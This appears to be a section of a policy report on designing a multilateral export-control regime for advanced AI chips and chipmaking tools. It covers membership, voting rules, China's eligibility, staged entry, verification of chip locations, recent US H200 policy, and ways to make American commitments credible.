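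| Shivakumar and colleagues | Wider than Wassenaar, adding Singapore, Israel and Taiwan | Slow China's advanced chip industry | Regular consultation | Not specified |
| Just Security | United States, Japan, Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Taiwan | Control chipmaking tools, later the whole chip supply chain | Not specified | Voluntary, backed by trade agreements and American law |

The proposals are weakest on how members would decide, which is what a government considering joining most needs to know. In CSIS's *Meeting the Technology Transfer Challenge*, William Reinsch describes a range from meeting every three months to discuss trends to reviewing and vetoing each other's exports. He expects the right answer to lie between these extremes and to be hard to reach.

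Casey cites sceptics who doubt that a new institution would add much to small deals over bottleneck technologies, such as the US–Dutch–Japanese understanding of January 2023. Wolf and Weinstein reply that ad hoc cooperation fades unless governments write it into law. The 2023 understanding supports both sides, since it has outlasted the leaders who made it but has not grown to include Germany or South Korea.

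### A small strict group or a large loose one

Political scientists have long argued that international agreements become weaker as more countries join. Gilligan (2004) illustrates the argument with the Treaty of Rome, whose six founders could integrate further because less enthusiastic countries stayed out. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff*, a statistical study of the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, found that both increased trade most when they had the fewest members. The effect shrank as membership grew and eventually became statistically insignificant. Size may not be the only cause, since the countries that joined later may have had less to gain.

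The older export control regimes suggest that disagreement among members does more harm than a large membership. The Australia Group, which controls chemical and biological goods, has more than 40 members and decides by consensus, as Wassenaar does. Yet Wolf (2024), in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, calls it the only regime that has recently made material changes to its controls, adding items such as novichok nerve agents and machines that make peptides. It is also the only one of the four regimes that includes neither Russia nor China. But nearly all governments condemn chemical weapons, and they have no comparable agreement about AI chips.

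A group of six suppliers could agree on strict rules for tools and chips but would do little about resale and rented computing power elsewhere. Letting every country in would not solve this either. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls, while nearly 150 have weak oversight. Many new members would therefore promise checks they could not yet carry out.

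The value of membership also depends on how many countries join. Each new member leaves less shared research money and fewer early deliveries of scarce chips for the others. Licence-free trade becomes more valuable as the regime grows, because each new member gives companies in the others another place to buy and sell. A small regime can therefore offer research money and early chip deliveries, while a large one would do better to offer easier trade.

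Countries left out of the regime may look for other partners. In December 2024 the Carnegie Endowment described a "strategy of control" that would keep the most advanced AI technology within a small club of American allies and exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the UAE. Its supporters want fewer places where spies could steal model weights and fewer countries racing to build powerful systems. Its opponents warn that excluded governments would turn to China. Saudi Arabia, which already faced American chip restrictions, had invested $400 million in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu.

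Gilligan concludes that the conflict between admitting more members and setting stricter rules disappears if members can accept different obligations. Importing countries could take on lighter duties than suppliers, as in a tiered climate club, without weakening the suppliers' rules, provided that importers could not vote on those rules.

### Who can block a decision

Consensus becomes much harder as a group grows. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of objecting to a new entry on the control list, regardless of what the others think. The table shows how likely the group is to adopt the entry.

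| Members | Any objection blocks the entry | Two objections needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74% | 97% |
| 42 | 12% | 37% |

Governments whose companies sell a lot to China would tend to object together, but requiring two objections to block a decision would still stop a lone government from blocking everyone else, as Russia does in Wassenaar.

Small members like consensus because it lets them veto new controls that would hurt them. Suppose a supplier sees a 50% chance that members will later adopt a control that costs it 3. A veto would save it 1.5 on average, more than half of the 2.5 that the first supplier needed in the earlier invented example. Granting the veto costs the founders no money, but the supplier could use it to block the control they wanted its help with.

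Members can also misuse their influence for commercial reasons. Reinsch recalls that some CoCom governments wanted to control a technology only once their own companies dominated its market, and were then happy to shut out competitors.

One compromise would give a vote on each product only to the members that make it. The Netherlands, Japan, Germany and the United States would then decide on controls for lithography machines and their parts, and a country with no sales at stake could neither block those controls nor impose them. Another compromise would let a member opt out of a control if it promised not to take the sales that others gave up.

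Members also need a rule for admitting newcomers. Schneider and Urpelainen (2012), in *Accession Rules for International Institutions*, point out that requiring unanimity lets weak members demand side payments from powerful ones. But it can also help powerful members, because an applicant may reform more than it has to if it values membership highly and does not know how stubborn the weak members will be.

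### A short list or a long one

A short control list costs members less and is easier to defend at home. But Lewis thinks the slogan "higher walls around fewer goods" is a poor foundation, because it dates from the 1980s, when governments mostly controlled hardware. He wants more attention to software and research. Wolf and Weinstein would add controls on particular buyers and uses, because it makes little sense to list goods that everyone sells. For AI compute, a list of top chips, memory and chipmaking tools would cover most of what matters, but it would not cover a Chinese company renting a data centre abroad.

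Longer control lists can also hurt members that export none of the listed items. Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter warn in CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* that cutting China's memory chipmakers off from ASML's machines and repairs would worsen a worldwide memory shortage. Memory prices had already risen by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. Countries building data centres would pay more for memory, even if they had no toolmakers.

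A regime can have too many purposes as well as too many products. Wolf and Weinstein want their proposed regime to address Chinese economic dominance, supply chains, human rights abuses and the military use of civilian technology, but they expect that trying to do all this at once would fail. In his 2024 testimony, Wolf adds that no ally will accept a control just to help American industry. Allies have to believe that the control serves their own security, so commercial motives would reduce S in the participation condition.

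Starting with a short list of controlled products reassures members only if they trust the list to stay short. Just Security proposes beginning with chipmaking tools and later adding inputs such as specialty gases and photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used to print circuits. Japan is a strong producer of such chemicals, so its government would consider the future loss of exports when deciding whether to join. A charter could limit the regime to named product groups and require every affected member's consent to add another.

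### Treaty or informal agreement

A treaty would be hard to abandon quietly, but it would take years. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, which approved the Chemical Weapons Convention more than four years after the government signed it. The understanding of January 2023 came less than four months after the American controls that prompted it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted in WorldECR (2025), favours controls agreed by small groups over "sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies".

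An informal agreement can have lasting effects if each member changes its own law and hires officials to enforce it. The agreement may also need to be in writing. Casey notes that Japanese law allows export controls that carry out an international agreement Japan has signed, so a public text would give Japanese officials a stronger legal basis than a private understanding. Japan and the Netherlands both imposed controls in 2023 on goods outside the Wassenaar lists, contrary to Benson and Linafelter's claim that they cannot. But Benson and Linafelter are probably right that broader commitments would need a lot of work from both countries' legislatures.

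Trade agreements offer a middle way. According to Just Security, the US–Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade gives Taiwan better access to the American market, and Article 5.2 requires Taiwan to incorporate the foreign direct product rule into its own regulations. Market access is a much larger reward than most the United States has offered for matching its export controls. Casey suggests Congress could make membership of a new regime a condition of future trade deals. But separate deals would give each country different terms and leave Washington at the centre of all of them.

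Any of these forms needs experienced negotiators. Benson and Linafelter report that the Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings, cut back its staff's contact with foreign governments and lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier deals.

### What a say in the rules is worth

One benefit of membership is a say in rules that also affect outsiders. The EU's debate about joining Pax Silica shows how governments weigh this benefit. *EU splits on US-led initiative* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that member states were still divided in April 2026 between access to AI chips and strategic autonomy. The EU signed in June. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* describes the case for joining as a chance to shape the rules from inside. Critics replied that Europe was giving up autonomy for a say in a group that Washington had created and chaired.

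The United States can offer several kinds of influence, and the more useful ones cost it more freedom.

| What members receive | What the United States gives up |
|---|---|
| Chairs of committees and working groups | Almost nothing |
| Consultation before new American controls | Speed and some secrecy |
| Exemption from extraterritorial rules | A means of pressure on members |
| A vote on the joint control list | Sole control of that list |
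| A veto over American sales to the target country | Freedom to trade chips for Chinese concessions |

Chairing roles are easy to offer other countries and still useful. When governments negotiated Wassenaar, Lewis writes, the Dutch chaired the plenary, the Norwegians the group on guidelines and the Germans the group on the control list. Everyone knew the initiative was American, but sharing the chairs built support and brought in experienced diplomats.

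A veto over American exceptions would be worth far more to the Netherlands or Japan, but Washington would be very reluctant to grant it. Allies could have used it to stop the United States from approving Nvidia's H200 for China, or from lifting controls on chip design software in return for rare earth magnets. A lasting regime probably requires at least consultation and the exemption from extraterritorial rules. Without them, a member would give up control over its exports and still face new American rules without warning. The AI Action Plan offers allies a part in developing new controls, but it also aims to "ensure that they adopt U.S. export controls", which leaves them little to decide.

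### Should China ever be eligible?

The case for a permanent coalition against China starts with Russia's record in Wassenaar. Junusova and Reinsch explain that Russia uses its seat to keep the arrangement from being directed against it, and members have no procedure for expelling it. China could do the same in a chip regime and would also learn which smuggling routes the other members had discovered. It has already used its seat in the Nuclear Suppliers Group to keep India out.

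The missile regime offers a precedent for the opposite view. Casey notes that by 1997 it had admitted Argentina, Brazil, Russia and South Africa, all of them former targets of the regime. The prospect of entry gave these countries a reason to change their behaviour. But members turned down China's application in 2004 because they doubted its export controls.

The precedent fits chips poorly, because those countries could show that they had cancelled a missile programme or tightened their export rules. China would have to prove that chips in civilian data centres were not helping its armed forces, and nobody yet has a reliable way to check this. China has also shown little interest in such terms. When Congress moved to put three export control measures into the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat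 to global supply chains*).

Whether China could ever join also affects other countries' decisions. A coalition that permanently excluded China would suit Japan, which worries about Chinese power, but it would raise the risk of retaliation for every member. Junusova and Reinsch report that European experts regard explicitly targeting China as a direct provocation. Toolmakers would also have to treat their Chinese sales as permanently lost.

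Offering China conditional entry would make membership easier to defend in Indonesia or the EU, and it would give China some reason not to retaliate. It would also worry suppliers, who might give up their Chinese customers only to see the United States admit China in a bilateral trade deal. If China did join, members would lose the advantage of being able to buy chips that China could not.

Governments could handle export controls and AI safety in separate agreements. A suppliers' group could restrict exports under criteria that, like Wassenaar's, name no country, and China would stay outside for as long as it failed to meet them. A second agreement could set safety limits on very large training runs and include China from the start, because such limits work only if every leading developer accepts them.

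### Entry in stages

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) explains why founders might admit countries one after another, starting with those that want the strictest controls. Suppose five countries want controls of strictness 9, 8, 7, 4 and 2 on a ten-point scale. If all five start a regime by consensus, they will agree on nothing stricter than 2. If the first three start alone, they can agree on 7. The others can join later, but they have to accept the existing rules, and because changes also require consensus, they cannot loosen those rules without the founders' consent.

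Countries that join later could block updates to the control thresholds, which for AI chips go out of date within a few years. Founders could avoid this by adjusting the thresholds automatically with a formula in the charter, or by giving new members a vote only after several years.

Countries can also join in stages, gaining more benefits as they take on more obligations. The United States did this in the 1980s for countries that copied CoCom's controls, and its 2024 licence exception works product by product. An importing country might go through three stages, shown here with invented costs and benefits.

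| Stage | What the country does | Added cost | Added benefit, spread evenly | Added benefit, weighted to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passes a re-export law and opens a licensing office | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Checks end users and reports large chip purchases | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Monitors who rents its data centres and admits inspectors | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Both schedules have total benefits of 9 and total costs of 7. If the founders spread the benefits evenly, the country stops after stage 2, because stage 3 costs 4 and brings only 3. If they save more of the benefits for the end, every stage is worth taking. The founders could therefore offer training and model laws first, then licence-free purchases up to a set size, and finally licence-free purchases of any size together with a vote on the rules for importing countries.

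Somebody has to decide when a country has completed a stage, and politics may influence that decision more than the published criteria do. Davis and Wilf's *Joining the Club* found that political ties explained who joined the GATT and the World Trade Organization better than gains from trade did, because members had enough discretion to recruit friendly countries. If Malaysia's government expected political ties to decide its application, it would have little reason to pay for inspectors. Founders could reassure it by letting a panel of several members, including importing countries, judge each application against the published criteria.

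## How can benefits be kept conditional and promises believed?

A country can join a regime, take the benefits and break the rules. The country that promised the benefits, which in most proposals is the United States, can also change its policy and stop providing them. Each failure makes the other more likely, because a member that expects to lose its benefits anyway has little reason to keep the rules.

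### When keeping the rules pays

Suppose a member could gain G once by cheating, for example by letting a large shipment of chips go on to China, after which the other members would expel it. Membership brings it a benefit of b a year. Its government values a benefit next year at a fraction d, called the discount factor, of the same benefit today. The member does better by keeping the rules if

b × d / (1 − d) > G

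The left side is the present value of all benefits from next year onwards. If b is 1 and d is 0.9, next year's benefit is worth 0.9 today, the following year's 0.81, and the series adds up to 9. A member that could gain 6 by cheating would therefore follow the rules.

Now suppose the founders provide half of the benefits in advance. The whole series, including this year's benefit, is worth 10, so the country receives 5 when it joins and then 0.5 a year. The founders spend as much as before, but the member now risks only 4.5 by cheating, so a gain of 6 would tempt it. If they provided everything on joining, the member would lose no benefits by cheating.

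Compliance costs make early payment riskier still, since an expelled member can stop paying for inspectors and licensing officers. If these cost 0.4 a year, a member that receives 1 a year loses 0.6 a year if expelled, a loss worth 5.4 today. A member that took half its benefits in advance loses only 0.1 a year, worth 0.9 today.

These calculations assume that inspectors always catch cheating. If they catch it only a third of the time, the first member's expected loss falls from 9 to 3. Founders can raise that loss by offering larger benefits or improving inspections, so more of one can make up for less of the other.

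### What a country keeps after a cut-off

An expelled member keeps whatever it has already received, such as downloaded model weights, but a cloud company can close its account the same day. Ending chip licences or servicing for chipmaking tools withdraws only part of the benefit. The member keeps the machines it has, but without new licences it cannot add more chips, and without servicing it struggles to repair its tools as spare parts run out.

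In a November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security used the threat of restricting future sales to control chips already delivered. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres already renting significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau cannot easily take the chips back, but an operator that ignores the deadline may be unable to buy the next generation of chips.

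Supporters of cut-offs argue that the threat of losing supply works because chips go out of date quickly. One GB300 from 2025 does the work of nearly four H100s, which Nvidia launched in 2022. A country cut off with 10,000 H100s would have had the equivalent of about 2,600 GB300s in 2025 and, if progress continued at that pace, only about 700 of the newest chips by 2028.

A country cut off from new chips could still use its old ones. Cloud companies typically plan to use their servers for five or six years, and better algorithms let the same chips run better models over time. Within a year or two, a cut-off would hurt a country that wanted to train leading models, but one that used its chips for translation or hospital records might not notice until much later.

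The delay matters most to impatient governments. If a cut-off does no harm until the third year, a government with a discount factor of 0.9 still risks losing 7.3 by cheating, compared with 9 if the harm began next year. A government that faces an election and has a discount factor of 0.6 risks only about 0.5, compared with 1.5. Obsolescence therefore gives a regime real leverage over countries with large AI ambitions, such as the UAE, but probably not over most importing countries. Cloud access or reserved computing capacity would be easier to make conditional for those other importers.

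### What would show that a member complies

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that most ways of checking compliance with an AI agreement would need years of research, but inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately. They assumed that the violator would be a well-resourced government. A regime aimed mainly at catching smugglers could use weaker tools.

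| Check | What it can show | Readiness in late 2026 | What the member gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Possible now, from sellers' and owners' reports | Some commercial secrecy |
| Site inspection | Whether the chips are there | In use | Control over who enters its data centres |
| Location signal | Roughly where a chip is | Feasible, but security is doubtful | Privacy about where its computers are |
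| Customer audit | Who rents the machines | Possible now, though front companies can hide the real user | Confidential business records |
| Workload check | Whether anyone is training a prohibited model | Mostly needs years of research | Possibly, details of what its companies and agencies compute |

A registry has to track the chips themselves instead of the invoices. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's chip revenue, but companies there used only 1% of the chips. Most of the rest were shipped directly to their final destinations elsewhere.

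Inspections work best alongside a registry. In June 2025, American officials checked goods and documents at Megaspeed in Singapore, with the Singaporean government's help. But *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Indonesian officials who raided the company's subsidiary in their country in 2026 found server racks without processors, which suggested that nobody had installed the chips there. Megaspeed denies allegations that it passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its regional subsidiaries. An inspector who visits one site learns little about a company that can move goods between several countries, so members would need to share their records.

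Location signals could reduce the number of visits. A server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out every large Chinese city. However, a smuggler who extracted the key could have another machine send the replies. Scher and Thiergart therefore think chips need better protection against tampering before anyone relies on this method.

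The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of how ready chip-tracking technology is. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require sellers to track advanced chips through inspections, company statements or location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) that the company already uses its Fleet Intelligence software to detect smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone.

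None of these methods would catch a Chinese company that rents chips in an approved data centre. Auditors would have to inspect customer records and find out who owns the customers. Checking what the chips are used for is harder. An operator could log everything its chips do, and inspectors could repeat a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust, but such computers do not exist yet. A less intrusive option, which would give inspectors access to the building but not to anyone's code, is to restrict how much data can leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still run models for users but could not efficiently join thousands of others in a training run.

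Singapore's position shows how much access a government might accept. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but can facilitate American checks on companies there. A multilateral regime would fit this position better than American rules do, because Singapore would be enforcing its own commitments.

Members would also need separate penalties for dishonest companies and dishonest governments. Indonesia raided Megaspeed's subsidiary in an inquiry the FBI had requested. If a country could lose its chips because of what its officials found, they would have a reason not to investigate. A regime could cut off the company first and penalise the country only if its government had helped the company or refused to investigate.

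### H20 and H200 sales to China

The calculation so far assumes that an honest member keeps its benefits. If the provider might end them in any given year even if the member is honest, future benefits are worth less, so the member loses less by cheating. The table again uses a benefit of 1 a year and a discount factor of 0.9.

| Yearly chance that the benefits end anyway | Present value of future benefits |
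|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 |
| 5% | 5.9 |
| 10% | 4.3 |
| 20% | 2.6 |

If a promise has a 20% chance of ending each year, it lasts about five years on average, not much longer than a presidential term. That risk alone removes more than two-thirds of an honest member's reason to keep the rules. The risk also makes a country want more of its benefits in advance, which further weakens its reason to comply.

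American policy on sales to China has changed often enough to make this risk realistic. The Trump administration restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, then relaxed the control as part of a trade agreement with Beijing. That December it went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, then its second-best AI chip, in return for a 25% payment to the US government.

The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains the arrangement. The chips are made in Taiwan and must pass through the United States, where an independent laboratory checks that they do not exceed the permitted performance. The government collects the 25% as a tariff when the chips enter the country. The tariff exempts chips for most American uses, so it may apply only to chips on their way abroad.

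This arrangement may not be legal. The law behind the tariff lets a president adjust imports that threaten national security, but this tariff looks more like a fee for permission to export. US export control law forbids fees "in connection with" a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Supporters can reply that the tariff might also apply to some chips that stay in the country. No court appears to have interpreted the ban on licence fees, so companies and governments could not be sure that a similar deal would survive a lawsuit.

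In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that China had received only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia H200 chips (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). The first deliveries to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. Each had American permission to buy up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Beijing refused most H200 deliveries, and one researcher thinks it wanted to build demand for Chinese chips instead (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

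Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China in November 2026. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the previous quarter, about 2% of its revenue. An interim chief executive was running Nvidia at the time, but later that month the company reinstated Jensen Huang, who has long argued for looser controls. In early December, US policy still allowed H200 sales case by case (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026), so Nvidia could apply to resume them.

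### How allies have reacted

Countries worry about different reversals in US policy. The Netherlands and Japan gave up sales of chipmaking tools partly to slow Chinese AI. When Washington lets Nvidia sell China better chips, their sacrifice achieves less and an American company profits. Importing countries have more to fear from a sudden tightening of export controls.

A war game about a trade conflict, run at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offers some evidence about the first group. Players represented governments. Kilcrease, who works there, said other countries "froze" their efforts to depend less on China once the United States put a trade deal with Beijing first (Export Compliance Daily's *Allies Viewed as Less Willing to De-Risk From China*). She thought Japan and the Netherlands would now have to ask how long any American position would last. But the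 players were not ministers with their own security worries, and Kilcrease left open whether governments would behave the same way.

Real governments have been steadier. Japan and the Netherlands have kept their 2023 controls even though the United States approved H20 and H200 sales to China. They may have done so because they see a danger in Chinese technology whatever Washington does. Distrust of the United States would be more likely to show when it asked for something new. The Dutch are resisting the MATCH Act, but their stated objection is to American interference in their laws, so we can't judge from their resistance how much damage those sales did.

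Tariffs on allies have added to the doubt. After the United States announced several trade deals in the summer of 2025, opposition politicians in Japan criticised their government for not getting its deal in writing. Kilcrease saw a real risk that the United States would raise tariffs again if it became unhappy with a partner. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that an emergency powers law does not authorise tariffs. The ruling removed one quick way to impose them, but the president can still use the national security law behind the H200 tariff, as he already has for steel, cars and lumber, all of which American allies export.

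The November 2026 rule was the latest surprise for importing countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it but acknowledged in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen such a rule written outside the bureau (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). The rule took effect three days after the government made it public, with two months for comments afterwards. The law firm Morrison Foerster also considers some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier data centre arrangements open to dispute.

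Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, said it was studying the rule's effects, which suggests Washington had not consulted it in detail. Still, within days its digital minister and Kessler agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology. A Thai vice minister said Thailand was prepared for the rule and would examine data centres more closely. Both governments need American chips, so their cooperative responses are weak evidence that they trust American promises.

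### Making promises harder to break

A law would be harder to reverse than a Commerce Department decision. The House's final version of the annual defence bill includes the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which contains the planned 18-month ban on Blackwell sales to China (The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). It would also give Congress power over advanced chip exports, according to Shepardson and Freifeld, so a president would find it harder to trade them for Chinese concessions.

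Allies might still hesitate to rely on Congress. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got the Gain AI Act removed from the same annual bill. Lawmakers advanced the new measures after a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, and their interest may fade. The Blackwell ban could end in mid-2028, and it would not cover the H200.

These bills would also do more to restrict China than to guarantee anything to members. The MATCH Act, for example, would not oblige officials to lift controls on an ally that complied late. Congress could make a stronger promise by writing a licence exemption for members into law and letting officials suspend it only after finding a breach. A later Congress could repeal the exemption, but only with the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

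Long-term contracts would protect companies more than they would protect governments. A Malaysian cloud company could agree prices and delivery dates with Nvidia for ten years, but Nvidia could not deliver without an American licence, and supply contracts usually excuse a seller whose government forbids the sale. The contract would need a guarantee that pays the buyer if Washington withdraws permission without showing a breach. In the earlier example, a 20% yearly risk of withdrawal reduced the value of future benefits to 2.6. Paying an honest member 5 in compensation when the benefits ended would raise that value to about 5.8. A member that cheated would lose the compensation as well as the benefits, so the guarantee would also give members more reason to comply.

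That guarantee is only as reliable as its funding. Members could pay into a common fund in advance and let several governments control it, so the United States could not stop a payment by refusing to approve a budget. The fund could also hold deposits from importing countries. In the earlier example, the member that took half of its benefits in advance risked 4.5 and could gain 6 by cheating. If it also had to leave a deposit of 2, refundable if it left lawfully, it would risk 6.5, so it would keep the rules. But a fund can only replace money directly. If a member lost computing power, the fund could pay another provider for it, but that provider would probably use American chips, so the United States might be able to block the purchase.

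An agreed dispute procedure would protect both sides from hasty decisions. A member accused of a breach could see the evidence and answer it before a panel from several countries. In an emergency, the United States could suspend chip sales before the panel ruled, but sales would resume after, say, 60 days unless the panel confirmed the breach. Members could also bring complaints, for instance if the United States approved sales to China that it had asked them to refuse. The panel could then release them from the matching control, which would give the United States a reason to hesitate before approving such sales.

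The United States may not accept such a panel. It has long argued that no outside body can review its judgements about national security, and in 2022 it rejected World Trade Organization rulings against its steel and aluminium tariffs for that reason. It might be more willing to let a panel decide narrower questions, such as whether a member had filed its reports or whether inspectors had found the chips at the locations listed in the registry.
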